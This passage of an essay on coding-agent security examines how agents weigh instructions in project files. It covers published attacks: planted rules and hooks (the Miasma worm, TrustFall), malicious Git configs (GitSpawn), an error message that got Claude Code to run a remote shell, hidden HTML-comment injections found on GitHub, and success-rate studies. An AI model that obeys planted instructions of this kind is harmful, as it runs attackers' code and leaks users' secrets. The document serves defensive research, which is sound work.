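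Instructions specific to a project can also displace the user's. Snowflake ranks the workspace's files above the user's own, and if two have the same name, it skips the user's. Codex also gives project files precedence, by placing them after the user's private file. That is sensible for matters such as indentation, where a shared project should follow shared habits. But OpenAI suggests that the private file include a rule to ask for confirmation before adding new production dependencies. A project's AGENTS.md could cancel that rule, and the user might never notice. Bouras and colleagues' harness ranks the user's instructions above the project's.

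An agent can end up obeying a forgotten file in much the same way. The code editor Zed uses the first file it finds from an ordered list of names. Galstian describes a repository where the team keeps AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md up to date, but an old .cursorrules file is higher on the list. Zed loads the old file and skips the other two.

Outside a Git repository, Hermes looks for instruction files only in the working folder, not in the folders above it. This is a useful precaution, because it means nobody can influence unrelated sessions by planting an AGENTS.md in a shared temporary folder. Hermes also puts what Nous Research calls a "provenance header" above each instruction file, but the header gives the file's path, not its author.

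### Testing delegation on four cases

If the user's request delegates limited authority, it should be possible to work out the limits in particular cases. One possible test is that the request covers an instruction in a file only if the instruction helps with the task, the user would expect the instruction's author to have a say in the matter, and the possible harm is small enough that the user wouldn't want to be asked.

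In the first case, the developer has just cloned the web shop and asks the agent to fix the failing test. The README tells contributors to install the dependencies with npm before running the tests. Nothing runs without these packages, so the request covers installing them. This carries some risk because it puts hundreds of strangers' packages on the disk, but the developer would have done the same by hand, and the lockfile determines which versions npm installs. If the README's next step requires administrator rights, or fetches a program from a server with no visible connection to the project, the agent should ask first. Even if the same person wrote both steps, the second could do far more damage, and a request to fix a test does little to justify it.

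The second case is an error message that recommends a fix. A snapshot test compares a program's output with a saved copy, and when the two differ, the test runner typically suggests updating the copy. If a snapshot test for the shop's invoices fails because a discount is missing, following the suggestion would make the test pass by saving the mistake as the correct result. The suggestion isn't an attack, but the people who wrote the test runner couldn't know whether the old invoice or the new one was right.

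A user who asks for a fix leaves the choice of fix to the agent, not to whoever wrote the message. The agent should therefore treat the message's recommendation as evidence, and often as very good evidence. When a compiler suggests a spelling for a misspelt function name, it is usually right, and the agent can easily check. Checking is especially important because any package that takes part in the run may have printed the recommendation.

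The third case, a comment that forbids edits to generated code, is also useful to the agent mainly as evidence. Some source files are written by another program, called a generator, and have a "do not edit" comment at the top because the generator's next run would overwrite any changes. If the discount error is in such a file, the agent can learn from the comment that the original is somewhere else. The right fix is to correct the original and run the generator again.

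The agent should normally respect the prohibition as well. Doing so does little harm, and a stranger usually gains little from it, as with the restrictive project rules that Claude Code applies before the user trusts the folder. But a hostile contributor could mark a file that contains a security flaw as generated, hoping that agents will leave the flaw alone. A more common problem is that the comment is out of date because the team deleted the generator years ago. An agent that can't find a generator should tell the user, and if the user has explicitly asked for a change to that file, the request takes priority over the comment.

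The fourth case is an AGENTS.md inside a third-party package. The rounding package might include one that its publisher wrote for agents working on the package, requiring a benchmark run and a changelog entry for every change. The agent doesn't have to follow that rule, even if the publisher is honest and the rule is good, because the developer asked for a repair to the shop and gave the publisher no say in how the agent makes it. The agent can still use the file as evidence of how the package works.

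Codex handles this case correctly if the developer starts it at the top of the workspace, because it then doesn't search the package's folder. If the developer starts it inside that folder, its documented rule is to read the publisher's file after the team's and give the publisher's file precedence. Some teams also copy a package into their own repository, where a tool that applies the nearest-file rule throughout would treat the publisher's instructions as the most specific. The publisher's advice on building and testing becomes relevant only if the developer asks the agent to work on the package itself, and even then it applies only to that package.

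The proposed rule gives sensible answers in all four cases, but a file's location isn't enough to decide any of them. To apply the rule, the agent has to know what the user asked for and what an action might break, and have some idea of who wrote the text.

### Relying on the model's judgment

An obvious objection is that this relies heavily on the model's judgment. OpenAI asks it to use "context, common sense, and careful judgment", but an attacker can write text that looks like an ordinary build step, and the model must read that text before it can decide whether the user would want it followed. OpenAI also instructs the model not to let lower-level text influence how it interprets higher-level principles, but a model that has been deceived by a file might break this rule. Ye and colleagues' finding that models recognise a speaker largely by how the text sounds adds to the concern, because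 a model might mistake a stranger's text for the user's even when the user has not delegated any authority to it. Some attacks through instruction files have also succeeded in experiments.

The Spec's examples give limited help with difficult cases. In one, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask, even though the user explicitly delegated authority to the page. That is surely correct, but almost anyone would stop at instructions this alarming. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle hard cases. OpenAI also acknowledged in both versions of the Spec that its models don't yet fully reflect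 it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported this acknowledgement in the newer version.

One argument for delegation is that people hire human contractors on similar terms. A builder renovating a kitchen follows the mixing instructions on a bag of plaster and takes a note about a gas pipe seriously, whoever left it, but wouldn't knock down a supporting wall because of an unsigned note. Most renovations go well even though clients don't write these rules into the contract.

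OpenAI itself compares the model to a conscientious employee who may politely push back, and compares agreeing on the limits of a complex task to a consulting firm submitting a scope of work. The agreement covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI adds that the limits shouldn't be so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they would get used to confirming everything. The limits are thus partly vague on purpose, and a list of permitted instructions complete enough to remove the need for judgment would probably be too long to write.

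The comparison does show that delegation can work without exact limits, but in some ways it makes the agent look more trustworthy than it is. A text that deceives a model in one session may well deceive it in thousands of others, and a popular package can reach all of them, whereas someone who deceives one builder has to start again with the next. A builder also has a reason to be careful that a model lacks, because he may have to pay for damage he causes. Clients don't rely on good judgment alone, either. They lock the study and keep their bank cards with them, and a harness can similarly prevent the model from taking some actions.

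Builders also usually have a better idea than coding agents of who is talking to them. They can recognize the client's handwriting, or phone the client and ask. A coding agent may get a colleague's comment and a stranger's comment in the same tool output, with no indication of who wrote which. OpenAI recommends that application developers tell the model enough about each tool for it to assess how trustworthy the output is and how much of it the user knows about. For a file in a Git repository, that could include who last changed each line and who approved the change, since a model can hardly judge whether the user meant to let an author influence its work if it can't identify the author.

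## Published attacks through files, packages and build output

Knowing who wrote a file only helps if the model gets to decide what to do with it. In some published attacks, a stranger's text leads the model to run a command or change a file, which a more careful model could have refused to do. In others, the harness starts a program from the repository before the model has read anything, for example while checking which files have changed, so a better model would make no difference.

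In most of the published cases, security researchers demonstrated the attack on their own machines and usually reported it to the vendor first. At least three were real attacks on users: the 2025 compromise of the Nx packages, a tampered release of the coding agent Cline, and the Miasma worm of June 2026.

### A settings file that the agent created

In August 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-54135, in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Cursor started the MCP servers listed in a settings file in the workspace. It asked the user before the agent edited an existing settings file, but not before the agent created a new one. Anyone who could get text into the agent's context could therefore try to get the agent to create the file, and Cursor would then start whatever program the file named. In Aim's demonstration, the text came from a Slack message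 that the agent had fetched for the user. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

Cursor treated a new file in the workspace as harmless. The file was on the user's disk and belonged to the user's account, so it looked like the user's own, but a stranger on Slack had determined its contents. The attack would have failed if the model had not followed the instructions in the Slack message, or if the harness had required the user's approval before starting an unfamiliar program.

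### Git settings that took effect before approval

On September 1, 2026, the security firm Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. None of them depends on a mistake by a model, and Manifold wrote that the vulnerability is not "in anything new." According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), these agents run Git in the background to check which branch they are on and which files have changed. Git reads some of its settings from a hidden folder inside the repository, and certain settings can name a program for Git to run. If an attacker has prepared those settings, a routine check by the harness runs the attacker's program with the user's privileges and outside the agent's sandbox.

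The agents differed in how early this happened:

| Agent | When the attacker's program could start | Situation on September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | Fix available since version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Before the user saw or accepted the trust dialog | No fix yet |
| Hermes | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | No fix yet |
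| Qwen Code, from Alibaba | Before the user had signed in | No fix yet |
| Grok Build, from xAI | At the user's first keystroke | No fix yet |
| goose, an open-source agent | When the user started a code review | Fix available since version 1.44.0 |
| Codex | While it collected information about the repository | Fix available since version 0.131.0 of the command-line program |

Cursor, the seventh agent, had also released a fix. According to OSV's advisory *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), the program ran before goose had contacted a model.

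The attack works only if the project arrives with its hidden Git folder intact, for instance in a ZIP archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick, because an ordinary clone doesn't copy these settings from the original repository. This makes it much harder to spread than an attack that works through any link to GitHub. But the software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that a client's archive or a colleague's folder is the sort of thing people give to an agent.

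The difference between a clone and an archive may also explain why the vendors overlooked the problem. When a user clones a repository, their own copy of Git writes the settings file, but unpacking an archive may put a stranger's file at the same path. The ownership check that Git introduced in 2022 doesn't catch the stranger's file, because unpacked files normally belong to whoever unpacked them.

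OpenAI published three advisories about Codex on the same day as Manifold's report, each for a different Git setting. In OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the attacker's program ran without an approval prompt and could read, change or delete the user's files. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) describes a similar result from Git's hooks, which are programs that Git runs at certain moments. The third, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), covers the desktop version of Codex, where the program ran with no trust prompt, no command approval and no "interaction with a model". OpenAI advised people who hadn't updated yet not to open folders from others if the folders still contained Git settings.

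OpenCVE lists a severity of 7.3 out of 10 for the first of these flaws and 9.8 for the last. The higher score is for a flaw that requires no action from the victim, but OpenAI says the user must open the prepared folder, so 7.3 seems more accurate for both. Neither flaw was on the US government's list of flaws with known attacks.

Several people found these flaws independently. Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs had reported the desktop flaw on June 2, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026), the advisory for a finding from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Vendors closed five of Manifold's reports as duplicates. If unconnected researchers keep finding the same flaw within a few months, attackers can presumably find it too.

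Code editors had the same problem years earlier. Visual Studio Code fixed it in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the workspace. The researcher Justin Steven publicly described the general attack technique in March 2022. When coding agents appeared, they again ran Git as soon as the user opened a folder.

The security company Sonar found that Claude Code ran Git before showing its trust dialog. Anthropic stopped this in version 2.0.34, from November 2025, though The Hacker News quotes Sonar as saying that a related issue remained. Manifold found the same start-up behaviour in a version from June 2026, and Anthropic fixed that too. However, the cloud review command could still start an attacker's program on September 1. paddo tested a slightly later version and found the start-up problem fixed, at least in non-interactive mode, but did not test the review command.

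paddo blames the method of repair. Anthropic removes dangerous settings at each point where Claude Code starts Git, so every new feature that uses Git needs the same protection, and the cloud review command didn't have it. Waiting for approval, as Visual Studio Code does, protects every feature at once. That method has a weakness of its own, because the attacker's program can still run once the user says yes. An agent could do both, which would protect users who haven't answered the dialog as well as those who answered it carelessly.

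These are ordinary bugs, and an attack that needs an unusual delivery and an old version of the agent is not a reason to stop using agents. But even after vendors fix them, safety will depend on more than the model's judgment. The Claude Code flaw came back seven months after a repair, in a product that changes almost daily. Many agents also start programs from a project on purpose, because developers want hooks and MCP servers, and the vendors don't intend to remove those features.

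### What vendors say about approved folders

When a project starts a program through one of these intended features, vendors tend to say that the user approved the folder. The main example is Adversa AI's TrustFall, in which a cloned repository contains settings that name an MCP server, and Claude Code starts that server as soon as the user accepts the trust dialog. Adversa AI notes that the server runs with the user's full privileges before any tool call. The same approach worked on Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

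According to FixVibeCode, a blog critical of the decision, Anthropic declined the report. Anthropic held that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's full configuration, so a program that starts afterwards is not a security flaw.

This argument has some merit. A harness has to prompt the user for approval at some point, and a developer who builds a stranger's project without an agent also runs the stranger's code. If every program that started after approval counted as a flaw, an agent couldn't offer hooks.

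The weak point in relying on users' consent is how little some dialogs told them. Adversa AI points out that Claude Code's general dialog had replaced one that warned about MCP servers and included an option to continue without them. Of the four agents in the comparison, only Gemini CLI listed the individual servers. Cursor gave a general warning about them, and Copilot's dialog didn't mention them. Users who accepted Copilot's dialog had not meaningfully agreed to the same thing as users who accepted Gemini CLI's, even if the same program started on both machines.

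Asking for consent also doesn't protect users if the program starts before they answer. Manifold found another case in Cursor's command-line agent, in a feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's own working files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that a cloned repository could run any command before the trust question appeared, and outside the sandbox even if the user had turned the sandbox on. An ordinary clone was enough, which makes the flaw more serious in practice than GitSpawn. Within three days of Manifold's report in July 2026, Cursor stopped commands from running before the trust question. It then closed the report as "informative", a label for findings without security impact, and published no advisory.

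xAI had used the same label for an earlier report of the Git problem in Grok Build, and closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of it. It is hard to see how a program that runs before the user has agreed to anything could have no security impact. The label has practical consequences as well, because users may not learn that they should update. paddo read Anthropic's release notes for the relevant versions of Claude Code and found no mention of the Git flaw there either.

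Mindgard reported in December 2025 that Cursor, when opening a project, could run a program from the repository instead of the copy of Git installed on the machine. The editor searched for Git by name, and the search included the workspace. When Mindgard published the details seven months later, Cursor had released neither a patch nor an advisory, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Approval can also apply to the wrong folder. A Claude Code advisory, reproduced by Vulners, describes a flaw in how the tool recognised folders the user had already trusted. Claude Code relied partly on a file inside the repository to identify the folder's project, and didn't check the file's contents. An attacker could therefore supply the location on which trust was based, making a hostile repository appear to be part of a project the user had approved earlier. The repository's hooks then ran without any dialog.

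Gemini CLI used to trust the workspace folder automatically when it ran unattended on a build server, where it might be reviewing a stranger's pull request. The OSV advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* warns that hostile settings in that folder could let an attacker run code on the server. Google changed the default, so whoever sets up an unattended run must now explicitly trust the folder first. This is safer, but a team that marks the folder as trusted once and then reviews every pull request in it is again trusting each one automatically.

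### An error message that recommends a command

In the earlier snapshot example, following an error message would have saved a wrong result, but it can also give a stranger control of the machine. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published in June for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in AI systems. They asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running. The agent followed the setup notes and installed the packages, then hit an error because the project would not work until someone initialised it.

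Claude Code ran the command given in the error message. The command started a setup script, which fetched further commands from a source outside the repository and executed them. The developer saw only two harmless status lines, but the attacker could now operate the machine remotely under the developer's account and read any passwords or access keys available to programs there.

Claude Code wrongly treated the suggested fix as a routine step because the project's own software had printed it. Anyone reviewing the repository would also have had to assume that its files showed what the setup would do, but the harmful part was elsewhere, and the attacker could replace it at any time without making a commit.

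The repository contained a setup script that ran whatever an outside source sent back. Hall and Engelbrecht emphasise that the repository contained no malicious code. The commands that took over the machine were indeed not in it, but this emphasis makes the attack sound harder to detect than it was. An experienced reviewer would object to such a script without knowing what it was going to fetch, and a model could do the same if it opened the script before running it.

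The attack therefore has elements of both kinds. The error message persuaded the model, but only to take an ordinary step that many developers would have taken. The model never evaluated the commands that did the damage. Hall and Engelbrecht note that Claude Code had decided only to fix an error and never decided to open a shell.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. Listing the scripts is feasible, and would take little work for a small project. Listing the downloads is harder, because a script can fetch something harmless when the agent looks and something else a minute later. Installing packages also normally means downloading and running other people's code, so a user who was warned each time would soon stop reading the warnings. Hall and Engelbrecht don't mention a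 reply or a fix from Anthropic. They also give no success rate, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

### Packages that used the victims' own AI tools

Nx is a set of tools for building large software projects, with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. *S1ngularity*, an account by Nx maintainer Strumpflohner, traces the attack to a program that checked the titles of pull requests on GitHub. If a title contained commands, the program could make the server run them. This flaw treats data as commands, as in SQL injection, and involved no language model.

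From there the attackers obtained the project's npm publishing token, a secret code that works like a password for programs. This was easier because Nx still had an old GitHub default that gave a project's automated jobs permission to change the repository. GitHub changed the default in February 2023, but existing projects kept the old one.

The malicious packages were available for about four hours. Their install script searched the victim's machine for sensitive data and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. According to GitHub's malware advisory, in OSV's *MAL-2025-41443*, the repository was created under the victim's own account. The script also tried to use AI tools already installed on the machine. According to the security company Snyk, it prompted Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q to list sensitive files, which may have been one of the first times malware used coding agents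 this way.

The malware in the packages was already running under the user's account, so it could start the agent and enter a request as if it were the user. It didn't depend on an agent reading a file with planted instructions. An agent can't easily distinguish such a request from one the user typed. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the attacker's text would have had the user's authority.

A model could refuse, since a request to list every password file on a computer is suspicious whoever makes it. But a refusal would have helped the victims only a little, because the malware could also search the disk itself. The Nx attack therefore supports one step in the argument for trusting local files, which is that someone who can run programs as the user can already do most of what an attacker would want. The AI tools were a convenience for the attackers. The mistake came earlier, when users' machines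 ran an install script because it came with a familiar package.

An npm package can carry a signed record that links it to the project's usual build process. The malicious versions lacked this record, which is how the maintainers knew they hadn't come from that process. npm installed them anyway because it didn't require the record.

The Nx team has since stopped using long-lived publishing tokens. npm now accepts new versions of Nx only from the project's own build process, and a maintainer must approve each release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Pull requests from outsiders no longer start automated jobs without permission, and Nx's tools check the signed record when they run the latest version. Strumpflohner says the critical mistake was that anyone who got into the repository could also publish to npm. npm's new default for install scripts would also have stopped the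 malicious script, except in projects that had already allowed Nx to run install scripts.

In a similar incident at Cline, another coding agent, the attacker may have got in through a language model. The project used an AI agent on GitHub to sort users' problem reports. The programmer Simon Willison explains in a post that text in a report could make the agent tamper with files that a separate release job later used, and that this job held the project's npm publishing secrets. A researcher had warned Cline about the weakness, but Cline didn't fix it promptly, and in February 2026 an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of its npm package.

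The tampered version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, and did nothing worse. Anyone who installed it before Cline withdrew it got it under the usual name and from the usual place. If the attacker did use the reported weakness, the attacker persuaded a model on a server the victims had never heard of, and greater caution by the models on their own machines would not have prevented that.

### The Miasma worm

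In June 2026 a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Miasma attacked software projects in two ways at once. One part published 57 malicious packages on npm, and the other added files directly to GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* analyses the second part. In one case it changed five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds. GitHub suspended his account during the incident, so his wife posted the warning to users.

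The worm's main file stole passwords and access keys for cloud services, npm and GitHub. It then used the stolen GitHub access to add itself to more repositories. To get the file to run on developers' machines, the attackers used ordinary features of the tools that developers already had:

| Tool | What the worm added to the repository | What started the malicious program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Gemini CLI | A start-up hook | The harness, at the beginning of a session |
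| Cursor | A rule describing the program as necessary setup | The model, if it followed the rule |
| Visual Studio Code | A task tied to opening the folder | The editor, without any agent |
| npm | A replacement for the project's test command | Whoever ran the tests, human or agent |

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven such launchers across the whole campaign, including two for package managers of other programming languages. The risk-monitoring company Dataminr examined what is said to be the worm's source code, now public, and found support for 15 tools, 13 of them coding agents. The attackers evidently planned to target more tools than they did in the campaign.

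SafeDep found matching files in 123 repositories, including one of Microsoft's. *AI Security Incident Case*, from the security company NSFOCUS, reports that 73 of Microsoft's repositories went offline within 105 seconds on June 5. The companies disagree on some dates, and all of them sell protection against such attacks, but SafeDep describes the files in enough detail for others to check its account.

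SafeDep first wrote that opening an infected project in Claude Code ran the malware "with no further interaction". Its later article qualifies this, noting that most of these tools ask a trust question once. The dialog was therefore a real but imperfect obstacle for newcomers, and a much weaker one for people who worked on the project every day. They had approved the folder when it was harmless, and in Claude Code that approval still applied. Their next pull brought in the hook, and their next session could start it. Codex requires users to review each new hook, which would have given them another chance to notice it.

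Git's record of authors would not have helped much either. The attackers changed Microsoft's repository with a real contributor's stolen token and backdated the commit to 2020, so it looked like old work by a known colleague. Other commits carried the name of GitHub's own automation. None of the commits SafeDep describes was cryptographically signed, which might have made a cautious team suspicious, but many legitimate commits are unsigned too. SafeDep couldn't establish how the attackers first got in.

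SafeDep advised anyone who had cloned an infected repository to delete the copy without opening it and clone again from a commit made before the attack. It also recommends treating unexpected changes to editor and agent settings as seriously as changes to code, since few teams review settings changes closely.

Cursor's rule was the only one of these launchers that depended on a model following instructions, and a model that reliably rejected malicious instructions would have ignored it. Such a model might also have caught the altered test command if it had read the project's settings before running the tests, though few developers would expect that of an agent asked to fix a failing test. The hooks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI ran before the model had received a request, and the Visual Studio Code task needed no model, so a developer could have lost their passwords by opening the folder,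 however good their model was.

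## How often attacks succeed and how often they occur

Hall and Engelbrecht's error message worked on Claude Code at least once. To decide how careful to be, a developer also needs to know how often an attack works on an agent that encounters it, and how often an agent is likely to encounter one. Researchers can measure success rates in a laboratory, but to find out how common attacks are, they have to survey published text.

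Researchers usually measure the attack success rate in experiments, which is the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's intended action. This rate is informative only for attacks that depend on the agent's decisions. When a harness starts a stranger's program before the model reads anything, as in GitSpawn, the program can run every time on a vulnerable version.

### Early tests on instruction files and READMEs

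Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, planted malicious instructions in the instruction files of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 314 of them, covering 70 techniques from a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and tried each one once in every set-up. When Cursor chose the model itself, the success rate was between 66.9% and 84.1%, depending on the project. On one of the five projects they also compared two models in both editors:

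| Model | In Cursor | In Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor but the less vulnerable one in Copilot, so the harness must account for a good part of these results.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The user asked the agent to refactor the code according to the instruction file that contained the attack, and both editors ran commands without asking for approval. Liu and colleagues also counted a trial as a success if the agent ran only part of the intended command, although 89.6% of the successes in a sample they checked by hand were complete. The models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have replaced them several times since.

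The reported rate of up to 85% for READMEs comes from Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*. They collected 500 READMEs from GitHub projects in five programming languages and added a plausible setup step to each that would send a private file to an outsider. For each experiment, they averaged the results from three random samples of 200 READMEs. A trial counted as a success only if the private data reached an external server, a stricter standard than Liu and colleagues used. But the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, another model from early 2025, and the researchers chose the most effective of several wordings they compared for the planted step. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives an even higher rate, about 91%, for instructions two links away from the README.

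The agent leaked the private file less often by email than by other means. In sets of only seven trials, it uploaded or copied the file in three to seven, but emailed it in only one or two. It had apparently learned to be wary of email, although the leak is just as bad however the file gets out.

Kao and colleagues also tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a simulation, and in 46% to 79% of trials the model called a function that would have leaked data. No file could leave the simulation, so these rates aren't comparable with the 85%.

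People did no better at spotting the planted steps. Fifteen participants who had experience with READMEs each reviewed three altered ones, and none identified a malicious instruction. The researchers had asked them to make the text clearer and hadn't mentioned security. A reviewer looking for attacks would presumably do better, but a maintainer approving a small documentation change probably reads much as these participants did.

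### How the task changes the risk

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, kept the attacks the same and varied what the user asked for. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 real repositories, 1,920 times in all, after planting malicious code in a build file or a test file. The code tried to send a secret to a server inside the test environment, and an attack succeeded if the secret arrived there. With about 480 runs for each task, the results were:

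| What the user asked for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a difference of up to 4.5 times, although 45.5 divided by 8.6 is 5.3.

Agents also seldom noticed anything wrong when running tests. Among runs where the agent had opened the malicious file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those that ran tests, and the agent warned the user in 11.3%. For runs that installed the project, the figures were 26.4% and 35.7%. In one repository, an agent asked to install the project read its package settings, noticed a suspicious install script and warned the user. An agent asked to run the same project's tests also read the malicious test file, but treated it as part of the test setup and ran it.

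These attacks work if the agent runs the code, even if it doesn't obey any text, and a user who asks for a test run has asked it to run the code. A developer who typed the test command by hand would also have started the malicious code, most likely without reading it first, so an agent that avoids the attack more than half the time may be doing better than its user. The request in the web shop, to fix a failing test, is closest to the bug-fixing task, which had the lowest rate, but the agent in the web shop ran the tests twice.

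Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Very short, vague requests lowered the success rate from 24.2% to 19.4%. In the example that Zhu and colleagues examine, the agent with the shorter request was no more cautious, but it ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the malicious file.

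The comparison between tasks seems fairly robust. Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, with another harness called OpenCode, and with Claude Code. Each time, attacks succeeded most often and drew the fewest warnings when the agent was asked to run tests, though Claude Code resisted the attacks best overall.

### How the place of the text changes the risk

For an attack through text to work, the agent has to open the file and then follow the instruction in it. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured these separately:

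attack success rate = reachability × compliance

Reachability is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file. Compliance is the share of those sessions in which it then does what the attacker wants, which in this study was to run a harmless script. The agent was OpenCode with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The user asked it to explain what a project did and how it was organised.

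When the instruction was in the README, the agent opened the file in roughly 90% of sessions, regardless of the project. Once it had opened the file, it followed the instruction 47.6% of the time in projects with a simple structure and 30.6% in those with many interacting parts, so the overall success rate fell from 44.0% to 26.5%. The attack succeeded 38% of the time in source files two folders below the top of the project but only 8.5% four folders down, partly because the agent often didn't get that far. An instruction file always reaches the agent because the harness loads it automatically. Day and colleagues rank instruction files as the entry point with the highest success rate.

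A file's location changes the risk by affecting whether the agent sees the text and how much authority the harness gives it. A stranger's AGENTS.md is more dangerous than the same stranger's comment deep in the source code, but location-based trust treats them the same because both are local.

An instruction file can also protect the agent. An AGENTS.md that prohibited running scripts found in the repository reduced the success rate of a README attack from 25.7% to 10.2%, across 1,000 sessions with the file and 1,000 without it. This looks better than the result for security rules in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the rule named the specific action the attacker wanted.

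The study's absolute numbers are less reliable than its comparisons. It tested one model, and in another experiment on the same ten repositories, a similar instruction near the top of the README succeeded only about 6% or 7% of the time. Day and colleagues don't explain why this rate was lower.

In all four studies the agent could act without asking the user. Permission prompts would lower the rates, though perhaps not by much if users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

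### Results from the model developers

Newer models do much better in their developers' own tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 report on its pre-release testing, gives a success rate of 0.41% for prompt injection in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker could change them in response to what the model did. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

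The attacker in the coding test had 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that worked, and if the attempts were independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would be

1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 56%

The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak spots. But a low success rate per attempt is much less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying than when someone has left a single note in a README.

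OpenAI's figures cover all kinds of agents, not only coding agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in material such as emails, web pages, uploaded files and code repositories succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time, so a model can resist attacks from its user very well and still be more vulnerable to text it finds while working.

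Both companies have released stronger models since the summer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September card, notes that resistance to attacks through outside content improved again.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Some evidence of how common such attacks are finally appeared in November 2026. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected every public issue and pull request that people created on GitHub from June to September 2026. (An issue is a bug report or request, which anyone with an account can usually post.) They added older items and comments from an archive going back to August 2025, for a total of 142.7 million. They also collected the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

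Issues and comments aren't files in the repository, but they become local content when an agent runs a command that fetches them.

Nakibly and Babo looked for text that GitHub doesn't show to human readers but that an agent receives in full. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that don't appear on screen. They chose this approach after a trial search for typical attack phrases, in which 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, many from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

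About 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments had hidden text. Two language models reduced these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI, but 60% of those contained only text from a project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. Without checking for templates, the researchers would have blamed thousands of contributors for text they hadn't written. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281:

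| What the hidden text does | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates a project's own agents | 1,519 | One agent tells the others that it has taken a task |
| Steers what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricts or exposes agents | 345 | A form tells agents to leave the human's section alone |
| Attacks someone else's agent | 43 | An outsider tries to obtain a project's access token |

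The READMEs contained four more attacks, but only two were distinct, because each also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. In one, a project's lead developer had hidden an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a digital token. The other, which may have been thoughtless rather than hostile, told agents to carry out a long installation and training run without asking the user to confirm.

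Of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, 24 addressed an agent that the project itself runs, most often one that sorts new issues. Nineteen were in repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so whoever wrote them had studied the project's set-up. But 11 of the 43 were copies of one bait issue that a single account posted in its own repositories to make agents promote the account, and some of the rest look like the work of security researchers. There were 15 attacks in June and 4 in September, but without the 11 copies there are too few to show a trend.

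On November 10, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that looks through old issues can still come across the attack.

### Hidden coordination markers

Two thirds of the confirmed items were notes that projects had left for their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim in the discussion, waits eight seconds and reads the discussion again, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the task. Other notes record a task's state, hand it over to another agent or give instructions to an AI reviewer. These notes rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 10.1 per million in September.

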